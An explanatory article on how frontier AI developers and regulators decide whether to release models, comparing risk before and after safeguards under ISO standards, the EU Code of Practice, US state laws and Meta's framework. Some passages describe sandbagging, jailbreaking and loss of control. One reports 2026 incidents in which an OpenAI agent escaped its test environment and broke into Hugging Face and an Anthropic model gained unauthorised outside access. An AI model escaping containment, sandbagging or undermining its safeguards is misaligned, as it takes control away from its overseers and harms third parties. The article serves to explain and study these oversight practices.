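# How frontier AI developers decide whether to release a model: repeated risk evaluation before and after safeguards

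## What it means to evaluate risk before and after safeguards

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, say they test new models for severe risks before releasing them. Most of this testing concerns biological weapons, attacks on computer systems and the automation of AI research. If a model looks dangerous, the company adds safeguards, tests again and then decides whether to go ahead. A developer's published rules for this process are called its frontier safety framework. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve companies with such a framework. Some of them have since replaced theirs.

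The pre-mitigation assessment estimates what the model could do, or what risk it would pose, without the safeguards planned for release. The post-mitigation assessment repeats the estimate with those safeguards in place. Safeguards, or mitigations, include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filters that catch misuse, monitoring, limits on who gets access, and security for the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy). The risk that remains with these safeguards in place is called the residual risk.

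### Assess, compare, reduce, assess again

The vocabulary of risk evaluation is older than the AI industry. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014, usually cited as Guide 51), a guide for people who draft safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Risk analysis means identifying hazards and estimating that combination. Risk evaluation means comparing the estimate with a tolerable level. Risk mitigation, which the guide calls "risk reduction", is any measure that removes a hazard or makes the harm less likely or less severe.

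The word "evaluation" causes confusion because AI researchers use it to mean a test of a model, such as a set of questions about virology. Such a test is part of risk analysis, and its score doesn't determine whether the risk is acceptable.

Guide 51 connects the terms in a repeated process. The maker of a product works out who will use it, what it is for and how people could foreseeably misuse it, then lists the hazards and estimates and evaluates the risk from each. If a risk is not tolerable, the maker reduces it until it is. ISO 31000, a guideline for organisations of any kind, describes the same process but makes the second assessment explicit. Under this guideline, an organisation chooses a treatment, carries it out, assesses how well it worked and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the organisation treats it further (ISO, 2018).

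The comparison needs a risk acceptance criterion, a rule fixed in advance for how much residual risk is tolerable. ISO says organisations should set it at the start, though they may revise it later. A company that picks its criterion after seeing the results can always pick one that the model meets. Older industries have numerical criteria, but frontier AI developers rarely state anything comparable. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) recount in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

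Under Guide 51, whether a risk is tolerable depends on "the current values of society". Under ISO 31000, the organisation sets its own criterion based on its values, objectives and resources, with some regard for its obligations and stakeholders' views. AI developers take the second approach, each setting its own limit, although the victims of an engineered pandemic may never have used the product.

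The two standards also differ on what to do when no treatment reduces the risk enough. Guide 51 ends the process only when the risk is tolerable. Under ISO 31000, an organisation can decide not to start or continue the activity, but it can also retain the risk "by informed decision", or even increase it to pursue an opportunity. If treatment is insufficient, the organisation should record the risk and keep it under review. A company could arguably follow ISO 31000 and still release a model that it considers dangerous. Ziosi and colleagues leave options like retaining a risk out of their account of mitigation, since accepting a risk does not reduce harm.

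### Why assess twice

An example in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) shows what each assessment is for. If a model could walk a would-be terrorist through the laboratory steps for making a bioweapon, its developer would have to ensure, with very high reliability, that no user could get this help, whether by restricting and monitoring use or by training the model to refuse. It would also have to keep the weights secure enough that nobody could steal them and run the model without those restrictions. If the developer couldn't prevent users from getting this help, it should not deploy the model, even internally. If it couldn't secure the weights, it should protect them as best it could and build no further models with such abilities until its security was good enough.

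Both duties depend on what the model can do with its safeguards off, which only a pre-mitigation assessment can reveal. That assessment also shows how much harm the model could do if its safeguards fail. Users find wordings that get round a model's refusals, which is known as jailbreaking. For that reason the UK government, in *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), recommended giving outside testers versions of a model without safety mitigations. Theft is worse because filters and monitoring run on the developer's own servers, so someone who steals the weights has a model without them and can retrain it to stop refusing. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) therefore distinguished "deployment risks", which come from people using a model, from "containment risks", which come from merely possessing one.

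Testing a model that has learned to refuse may measure its willingness to answer rather than what it knows. For example, in the version of Microsoft's framework that METR compared, the "low" level for weapons risk included a model that "does not respond" to questions about such attacks. Under that wording, refusal training could lower a model's risk rating without changing what it knows.

The post-mitigation assessment estimates the risk that users and the public would face, so it has to examine the safeguards as closely as the model. Under ISO/IEC's guide, designers should first try to make the product itself safe, then add guards, and only then rely on instructions to the user, because experience shows that even well-designed guards "can fail or be violated". Most AI safeguards are guards in this sense, because they stand between the user and an ability that the model still has. Removing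 dangerous material from the training data comes closer to safe design. ISO likewise notes in the definitions to *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018) that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". A developer therefore needs evidence that its safeguards work. Much of that evidence comes from red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to get the forbidden help.

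### Capability as a stand-in for risk

A full estimate of the risk from a model would cover how many people might try to build a weapon with its help, how far they would get, what might stop them and how many people would be hurt. Developers have very little history on which to base such an estimate, but they can measure what a model can do before they release it. Most frameworks therefore rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability fixed in advance that trigger required safeguards or a decision. METR found them in nine of the twelve frameworks. One of Anthropic's, for instance, was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Thresholds are also practical because they can be tied to specific, testable observations. The UK government wanted companies to do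 this so that people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed a threshold.

Capability is an incomplete measure of risk. A model's ability to help with a weapon doesn't depend on how many people want one or how good the defences are, though the risk does. Ziosi and colleagues argue that capability thresholds often neglect this sort of context, and that safeguards are hard to justify or calibrate when they aren't tied to a concrete scenario of harm. Some harms, such as those to fundamental rights, don't show up in a model's performance. Frameworks also tend to treat each domain separately, so they seldom explain how to judge several moderate risks together.

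Thresholds also involve an implicit choice of baseline, since "help" means help relative to something. In 2023, Anthropic compared its models with search engines and textbooks, and deliberately excluded other companies' language models to avoid a "race to the bottom". The worry is reasonable, because if every developer compares its new model with a rival's latest, each release can seem to add little risk while the total risk keeps rising.

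Test quality also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability. Elicitation often falls short. Testers may give the model fewer attempts, less computing time or poorer tools than its eventual users will have. A developer can allow for this error by keeping a safety margin between the test results and the threshold. It may also have to record a cannot-rule-out finding, which means the evidence does not exclude a dangerous capability. This is a weaker claim than "the model is dangerous", and frameworks have to specify whether it should trigger the same safeguards.

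Capability thresholds mostly stop working as a stand-in for risk once safeguards are added. A filter does not change what the underlying model can do, so a model that was over the threshold before is still over it afterwards. The developer needs another rule for deciding whether the risk has come down far enough, and the frameworks in METR's comparison were vague about this. Anthropic's aimed for "acceptable levels" of risk, and OpenAI's required that risks be "sufficiently minimized". Some developers make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, but somebody still has to decide how safe is enough. Standards bodies have not settled this either. A draft European standard, *AI Risk Management*, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but leaves the levels to them.

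### The possible outcomes, and when they arise

A developer that has made the comparison has roughly seven courses open to it:

- Proceed, releasing the model with the planned safeguards.
- Proceed with restricted access, for example by admitting only vetted users at first.
- Strengthen the safeguards and assess again.
- Test more, because the evidence is too thin to support a decision.
- Withhold the model from release, while perhaps still using it inside the company.
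- Stop development, because even possessing a more capable model would be too dangerous.
- Withdraw a model already in use, or cut back what people can do with it.

Companies can combine these courses of action. A developer might withhold a model from the general public but let a few trusted organisations use it while the developer strengthens the safeguards. Not every framework provides for every course of action. In METR's comparison, nine companies stated conditions for halting deployment and eight stated conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI stated conditions only for halting deployment, while Magic and NVIDIA stated them only for halting development.

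The realistic options depend on when the decision is made. A decision point is a stage at which named people must choose among set options before work continues. A model's lifecycle has five obvious decision points.

Before training, there is no model to test, so the UK government suggested testing earlier or similar models and extrapolating from how their dangerous abilities grew with size. The evidence is weakest at this stage, but the developer also loses the least by stopping. During training, developers can test intermediate versions at checkpoints chosen in advance, compare the results with the forecast and pause if the model's dangerous abilities exceed it.

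Before internal deployment, the company decides whether its own staff may use the model, often well before any outsider can. This decision is the least visible of the five. Ziosi and colleagues report that far less is known about how developers make it than about how they decide on public releases, and some researchers suspect that internal rules for it are largely absent. Yet a model in internal use can already be stolen, and insiders can misuse it.

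The post-mitigation assessment matters most just before public release, when the developer can test the finished model and its safeguards together. After release, real use provides evidence that laboratory tests cannot. The earlier assessment can also become outdated, since a model that gains access to new tools may be able to do things its testers never saw. A company that serves the model from its own computers can still tighten filters or switch the model off. A developer that makes an open-weight release, publishing the weights for anyone to download, run and alter, can do neither. The UK government advised deploying models in small or reversible ways before large or irreversible ones.

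### Where the practice came from

The main ideas became public within about eight months. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had suggested that AI companies adopt "responsible scaling policies", and Anthropic was the first major developer to publish one, effective on 19 September 2023. The policy defined ascending AI safety levels, modelled loosely on the levels that US laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could build more capable models but could not yet meet the safety requirements for them. It defined only the levels nearest to its current models and promised to define the next ones before it needed them.

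A week later METR, then the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team and called ARC Evals, published its general account of the idea. METR defined a policy of this kind as one that specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. It hoped the conditional form would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry. METR did not expect voluntary promises to be enough. It also said that if rivals' work posed unacceptable risks and every other remedy had failed, a company might in some scenarios continue scaling, as long as it told its employees, its board and the authorities that doing so was no longer safe.

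The UK government's paper followed in October 2023, shortly before the UK hosted the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November. It listed practices that developers could choose to adopt, but it covered the full sequence of setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to mitigations at each threshold, reassessing the residual risk once those mitigations are in place, and preparing to pause if they are not.

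At the next summit, in Seoul, sixteen organisations agreed to a version of this, which the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The organisations would define thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" and proceed only if they judged that residual risk would stay below those thresholds. In the extreme, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". They committed to assess risks before release, but to do so before and during training only "as appropriate". They would choose their own thresholds, with input from governments and others. Separately, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds, as the UK government reported in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

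## European and Californian rules: when a developer may proceed

The Seoul commitments were voluntary, but the European Union has since given a similar procedure some legal force. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic risks", large-scale risks that arise specifically from the abilities of such models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

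The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice that sets out steps for meeting these duties. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025. The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers severe risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the English text, along with a statement by the experts. They expected the chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could meet the computing threshold within a few years.

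Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign can show in some other way that it complies with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Light tests during development, a full assessment before release

Under the Code, a developer first writes a frontier safety framework and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. In the framework, the developer sets trigger points for running tests lighter than a full assessment, such as automated ones, throughout the model's life. A trigger point could be a date, an amount of computing used in training, a stage of development, or the point when more people get access to the model or the model gets new tools. If these tests, monitoring after release, or a serious incident raise concerns, the developer either investigates further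 or carries out a full assessment.

A full assessment has four steps, much like the loop in the ISO standards. The developer identifies the risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they aren't, adds safeguards and starts again. It must do this at least before it puts the model on the European market, and again if something later undermines its conclusions. The Code does not explicitly require a full assessment before internal deployment. Its rule on when to proceed covers internal use too, but the developer could arguably base that decision on the lighter tests.

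Every developer has to consider four risks:

- Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks.
- Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. For each risk, the company describes scenarios in which the harm could happen, tests the model, gathers evidence from outside the model (such as past incidents and interviews with experts), and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The Code allows estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", so a company can complete the procedure without giving a numerical probability.

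Under the Code, testers must try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as people who might misuse the model would, and must give the model the tools its users are likely to have. They must also try to prevent sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Where appropriate, they get the version of the model with the fewest safety measures, which gives the developer its pre-mitigation assessment. They must then test the safeguards under attack. The more the developer's decision relies on a safeguard, the more thoroughly they must test it. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most types of test.

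Qualified outside evaluators must normally run tests as well. A developer can go without them if the model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early but failed to appoint anyone suitable. In the second case, the developer must consider the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

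Under the Code, developers set their risk acceptance criteria in advance, mainly as "systemic risk tiers". These are measurable thresholds based on what a model can do, though a developer may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. For each risk, at least one tier must lie above what the model has reached. The developer's framework also describes the safeguards each tier would require and forecasts when the company expects to build a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far.

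The developer must then explain why using its tiers keeps the risk acceptable. Like the draft European standard on AI risk management, the Code lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable, but under the Code the developer has to defend that choice to a regulator.

The Code requires a developer to decide whether each risk is acceptable and whether the overall risk is. A model could fall just under the limits for biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation and still pose an unacceptable risk overall. The Code gives no method for combining the risks, which is hard to do when one estimate is a percentage and another is the word "moderate".

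The Code also requires the developer to keep a safety margin that allows for three possibilities. First, the model may become more capable after testing if the developer trains it further, connects it to new tools or lets it use more computing on each answer. Second, the tests may have missed some abilities because of weak elicitation, so the developer must consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. Third, the safeguards may fail because users get round them, someone switches them off or the model itself undermines them.

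The Code doesn't specify how large the margin must be, only that it must be "appropriate" for the risk. Two companies with identical evidence could therefore keep different margins and reach opposite decisions.

### Proceeding or not proceeding

Measure 4.2 of the Code contains the central rule. A developer "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not acceptable, or if the developer can foresee that they soon won't be, it has to bring them down before going on. It does so in three ways:

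- It holds the model back, restricts access to it, withdraws it or recalls it, "as necessary".
- It adds safety or security measures.
- It carries out another round of identifying, analysing and judging the risks.

Restricting access can mean changing the licence or the terms of use. Elsewhere, the Code gives the example of admitting only vetted users at first and adding more as monitoring shows how people use the model.

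Unlike ISO 31000, Measure 4.2 doesn't let a developer knowingly retain a risk that it could not reduce enough. It also lacks the exception in METR's 2023 account for a developer whose rivals are proceeding with equally dangerous models. The Code is therefore stricter on paper than either, but the developer writes the criteria that determine how strict it is in practice.

The Code gives less specific guidance when evidence is weak, and it has no separate rule for when a developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability. Its preamble calls for precaution where poor data prevent a complete assessment, and the safety margin should make a badly tested model harder to accept. The Code allows a developer in this position to treat the model as if it had the capability, test again, or argue that the margin already covers the doubt, provided the developer can justify its choice.

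### An invented example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a company estimates that its new model, without safeguards, would create a 2% chance per year of a mass-casualty attack that could not have happened otherwise. The company has already set its limit at 0.1% per year. The remaining risk is 2% times the share of the risk that the safeguards fail to stop, times the share of exposure that remains if the company restricts access.

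| Situation | Share of risk stopped by safeguards | Remaining risk per year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0% | 2% | Add safeguards |
| First safeguards | 90% | 0.2% | Strengthen them |
| Stronger safeguards, best estimate | 97% | 0.06% | Check the uncertainty |
| Stronger safeguards, plausible range | 94–99% | 0.02–0.12% | Do not proceed yet |
| Same safeguards, half the exposure | 94–99% | 0.01–0.06% | Proceed with restricted access |

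To meet the limit with full access, the safeguards must stop at least 95% of the risk. The best estimate is 97%, so a company that looked only at this figure would release the model. But the evidence is also consistent with safeguards that stop only 94%. In that case, twice as much of the risk would get through (6% instead of 3%), and the model would exceed the limit.

The company could improve the safeguards again, or test them more thoroughly to try to narrow the range. Restricting access is often faster. If it halves the exposure, even the pessimistic figure falls to 0.06%. This assumes that halving access also halves the risk. Halving the number of users at random might do so, and careful vetting might reduce it further. But the reduction would be smaller if a determined attacker could obtain a vetted account.

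The gap between 0.06% and 0.1% is the safety margin for the remaining errors. With safeguards at their pessimistic level and access restricted, the company stays within its limit as long as the risk without safeguards is below about 3.3% per year. If poor elicitation had led the testers to report 2% when the true risk was 4%, the pessimistic figure would be back at 0.12%. The same would happen if the estimate was right on release day but the company later gave the model tools that doubled the risk. Two errors that would each fit within the margin may exceed it together.

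Developers rarely have good enough evidence for a calculation like this, and the Code doesn't require one. A company that rates its unmitigated risk "high" and its safeguards "strong" still has to decide whether it has left enough room for error, but nobody can check that decision by calculation.

### The danger of testing until a model passes

Testing again is a sensible response to a failed assessment, but it also creates another chance for inadequate safeguards to pass by mistake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a set of safeguards is too weak and each round of testing has a 10% chance of wrongly passing it. The chance that five independent rounds all correctly fail the safeguards is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A developer that runs up to five rounds and stops at the first pass would therefore release the inadequately protected model in about 41% of such cases, even if it ran every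 test honestly and never changed the pass mark.

Real rounds differ from this calculation. The developer usually improves the safeguards between rounds, so a later pass may well be genuine. The rounds are also unlikely to be independent. If all five use the same questions and share the same blind spot, the chance of at least one false pass is lower than 41%, but a second or third pass adds little evidence that the safeguards work. The developer may also fix only the attacks that the last round found. The safeguards then become better at passing the test without becoming much better at stopping attackers, and the chance of a false pass rises with each round.

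The Code offers some protection against developers repeating a test until a model passes. Tests must have "internal validity", which a developer might show with large enough samples, checks of statistical significance and repeated runs under different conditions. Running a test many times is good practice if the developer counts all the results. The developer must also report all test results relevant to understanding the risk, so the AI Office should be able to see that a pass came after four failures.

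The Code does not limit the number of rounds or require a stricter pass mark in later ones. It also lets a developer reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. This saves work, but a developer that repeats only the tests it failed will correct failures that were due to chance without rechecking any passes that were also due to chance.

A careful developer could decide in advance how many rounds it will run and make each one strict enough to keep the overall chance of a false pass low. With a 2% chance of a false pass in each of five rounds, the chance of at least one is just under 10%. The developer could also keep a set of attacks secret from the team that builds the safeguards and use it only for the final test.

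### What the developer must write down

The developer must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. Under the Code, this report contains a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer must also describe how it decided to proceed and whether anyone outside the company, such as a government or an evaluator, influenced the decision.

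As part of the supporting evidence, the developer compares the model's risk before safeguards, when testers have fully drawn out its abilities, with its risk once safeguards are in place. The developer also supplies at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder to show only reassuring ones.

In the report, the developer explains its assumptions about how people will use the model, what it remains unsure of, and the limitations of its safeguards. If no outside evaluator took part, it has to justify that.

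The developer does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report before releasing the model. It may send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith and the developer promptly supplies a shorter version with its reasons for proceeding. Most of the evidence can therefore arrive up to three weeks after the public starts using the model.

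For its most capable models, the developer must generally send an updated report at least every six months. It must also update the report when something seriously weakens its justification, such as an incident or a better testing method. If the developer plans a change to the model that would seriously weaken the justification, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version. The Code requires the developer to publish at most a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to deal with the risks.

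The Code doesn't specify who should make the final decision, but it describes one division of responsibilities that it presumes sufficient. A board committee or another independent body oversees risk management. Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks those activities create. Another executive, who must not run those activities, supports and monitors the process, and an internal auditor or someone similar reports to the board on whether it works. The head of product may still take part in the decision, but an executive at the same level is responsible for checking it.

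### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The European Commission's *Article 93* also allows it to request that a provider withdraw or recall a model. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory promises to take these measures, among others, on its own initiative.

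The Commission has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the Code had asked for an AI safety unit of 100.

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for the providers of the most advanced models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". The Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

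In those incidents, in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office reportedly found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The Office asked about every containment breach by a model and how the companies had changed their risk assessments as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

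In early December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The outcome may depend on whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, and both breaches happened during testing, so some lawyers doubt that it applies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If those lawyers are right, the Commission would have much less power over decisions that developers make before release. At those early stages, it would be largely up to each signatory whether to keep its promise not to develop or use a model with unacceptable risks.

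### California requires disclosure, not a limit

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on advanced AI that was stricter than its successor, SB 53. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires large developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier safety framework.

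California requires the framework to explain how the company identifies, assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks, secures the weights of unreleased models and governs internal use, according to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The explanation must cover how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. California therefore requires developers to have a procedure for deciding on extensive internal use, whereas the EU is still working out how far its law applies before release.

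Developers must also publish the results of their risk assessments and say whether outside evaluators took part. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), they can do this in a system card, the document that many companies already publish with a new model. If an assessment covers catastrophic risk from internal use, they send it to a state agency instead.

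SB 53 sets no limit on risk. It requires a developer to publish its own rules and follow them, with civil penalties for violations, as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* records. A developer can therefore comply with the law even if its rules are lenient. The EU Code doesn't set a numerical limit either, but a signatory must adopt criteria for acceptable risk, justify them to the AI Office and hold back a model that fails them. California relies more on public scrutiny, since anyone can read and criticise a developer's reasons, while in Europe the detailed version goes to the regulator.

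New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will soon impose similar rules. Governor Kathy Hochul had already agreed changes with the legislature when she signed it in December 2025, objecting that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The amended Act follows SB 53 closely. Large developers will have to publish frameworks that explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Davis Polk, so they will still choose the thresholds themselves.

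The amendments also changed which companies count as large, basing the test on a developer's revenue instead of the computing it uses (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write detailed rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so developers may not know exactly what New York expects until some time after the law takes effect.

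## Meta: a risk level before safeguards and a decision after them

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* requires a formal decision at the end of each of the two assessments. Two senior officers first rate the model's risk without safeguards, and the rating determines what the company must do before release. Once the safeguards are in place, staff assess the risk again and one of the officers decides what happens next. The framework, dated 7 April 2026, replaced a first version published on 3 February 2025.

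The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It applies to a model that is likely to be more capable in one of these areas than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models anywhere. It also applies to a model that is likely to be as advanced as one Meta has already judged dangerous without safeguards, and to any model trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The procedure has three stages, which Meta calls "anticipate", "evaluate and mitigate" and "decide".

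### Anticipating what the model could do

Staff first write down what they expect the model to do, how much computing it will need, what it is for and who will get access. They then choose a reference class, meaning existing models from Meta or other companies that they expect to be comparable. They test these models too, and use them during development to judge whether the new model is performing as expected. Unexpected progress can trigger further tests.

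The risk rating depends on threat scenarios. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent and works back, with outside experts where appropriate, to the events that could cause them. One such outcome is the spread of known medium-impact biological or chemical weapons to people with little or moderate skill. In one scenario, a small group gains enough scientific ability to carry out complex laboratory work. A model could help by supplying PhD-level specialist knowledge or by explaining technical material to non-experts. Using these scenarios ties the thresholds to concrete harms, as Ziosi and colleagues wanted, but Meta withholds the detailed steps for security reasons, so outsiders can't check whether the tests cover them.

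Meta's framework covers an outcome only if the same people could not achieve it today, at the same scale or cost, without general-purpose AI. Like Anthropic's 2023 baseline, this excludes rival models from the comparison. Elsewhere in the framework, however, Meta defines an uplift study as an experiment whose control group may use existing AI models, including rivals'.

The main test is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being "a material factor" in the outcome. Two reasonable people could disagree about what is material. The cybersecurity tests make it more exact:

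1. Testers give the model simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. If it scores below 75% in every category, they rate it moderate or lower and can stop there.
2. If it reaches 75% in any category, its rating is provisionally high, and Meta will not deploy it in the planned way until it has passed through harder tests.
3. The harder tests confirm a high rating if, for example, the model breaks into a realistic corporate network from start to finish at least once in ten attempts without setting off an alert.

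The second step is a sensible rule for incomplete evidence, because it assumes the worse answer until someone has done the work.

### The first checkpoint: a rating without safeguards

For the pre-mitigation assessment, testers typically use a version of the model without safety mitigations. They may retrain it to stop refusing, and they give it tools and ample computing power. They also read its attempts to find failures that would be easy to fix. Meta withholds some tests from the teams that train the model so those teams can't tune it to pass them.

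The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then assign one of three levels. The last column of this table gives the 2025 version's label for each level.

| Level | When it applies | What Meta may do (2026) | Label in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Deploy, with safeguards that depend on the tests and the type of release | Release |
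| High | Deploying the model could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Deploy only after validated safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower | Do not release |
| Critical | Continuing to develop the model could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deploying it could uniquely enable one and safeguards can't fix this in the planned deployment | Develop only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels"; deploy only on the same condition as for high | Stop |

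High and critical ratings also require tighter control over the model's weights. At the critical level, Meta promises to prevent theft and tampering only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The high level has no such qualification, so Meta's commitment is less strict for the more dangerous models.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) described the new version as "more rigorous". It is more rigorous in one respect, because Meta can now rate a model high even if the help it gives is real but replaceable. Under the 2025 version, Meta mainly considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning that it would be an essential, controlling factor. Version 2 also added loss of control as a risk, named the responsible officers and specified what Meta must publish.

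Meta loosened its stop rules. A critical rating used to mean "Stop" and now means "Develop with Mitigations", so the rules no longer contain a flat instruction to stop. For high-risk models, the rules may have changed less than the labels, since Meta could arguably have released a model under the old wording once safeguards had brought its risk down to moderate. More models will trigger the new rules, however.

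### The second checkpoint: a decision with safeguards in place

Before the second decision, testers attack the safeguards. They assume a skilled attacker with up-to-date jailbreaks if people can use the model only through Meta's products or servers. For an open-weight release, which Meta could not reverse, testers also assume the attacker can retrain the model. Staff then assess the residual risk, usually by analyzing how much the model could still contribute to each scenario with the safeguards in place.

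The relevant research or product teams review this assessment, joined by a multidisciplinary team "as needed". According to Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director then does one of three things:

- Request further testing or information.
- Require more safeguards or improvements.
- Approve the model for deployment.

The list does not include refusing to release the model. A model is not released unless someone approves it, and the conditions in the table forbid approval while the residual risk is above moderate. The officers could also narrow the deployment plan. Meta distinguishes five kinds of deployment: use by its own staff, access for vetted outsiders, trials on a small share of users, general release in its products, and open release. A safeguard that is too weak for one of these may be good enough for another. If a model is critical because its risk "cannot be mitigated in the proposed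 deployment context", changing the plan is the only way to release it.

A halt to development works similarly but happens at the first checkpoint. After a critical rating, Meta may continue only once it has finished its risk assessments and its safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. The framework never requires anyone to declare a project over, and it doesn't limit how many times the officers can send a model back, so Meta could keep testing a model until it passes.

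Unusually, Meta gives some numerical acceptance criteria, though it calls them illustrative. One uses BioTIER, a set of prompts about dangerous biology from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The model with safeguards must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical jailbreaks. The 40% threshold is very lenient. If attempts were independent, an attacker who failed 40% of the time would fail three times in a row only about 6% of the time. Meta says it may demand more from more dangerous models.

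### What Meta has to publish

Meta promises a "preparedness report" for each general or open release of a model that the framework covers. The report must give the risk level before safeguards and the test results, and describe how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. It compares the results with those of the reference class. It must also contain enough evidence to justify the residual-risk rating, disclose known problems that could make the tests misleading, and explain how the company reached its decision. Meta can remove trade secrets but should normally explain any removal.

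A major incident or a move from closed to open release requires a prompt update. Significant new tools can require a new report if they materially increase dangerous abilities. A model with smaller changes keeps its old risk level. Meta says it will regularly assess the risk of internal use and send the authorities a summary "as appropriate".

Meta requires a lighter check for trials on a small share of users. If the trial model is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than anything Meta has already deployed, staff make a preliminary assessment. If that shows materially higher risk, they must add sufficient safeguards before the trial. Meta publishes the findings only in its report on the eventual release, after some users have already had access to the model.

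### Muse Spark: high before, moderate after

Meta unveiled Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, one day after the date on the new framework. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, describes how Meta applied the procedure.

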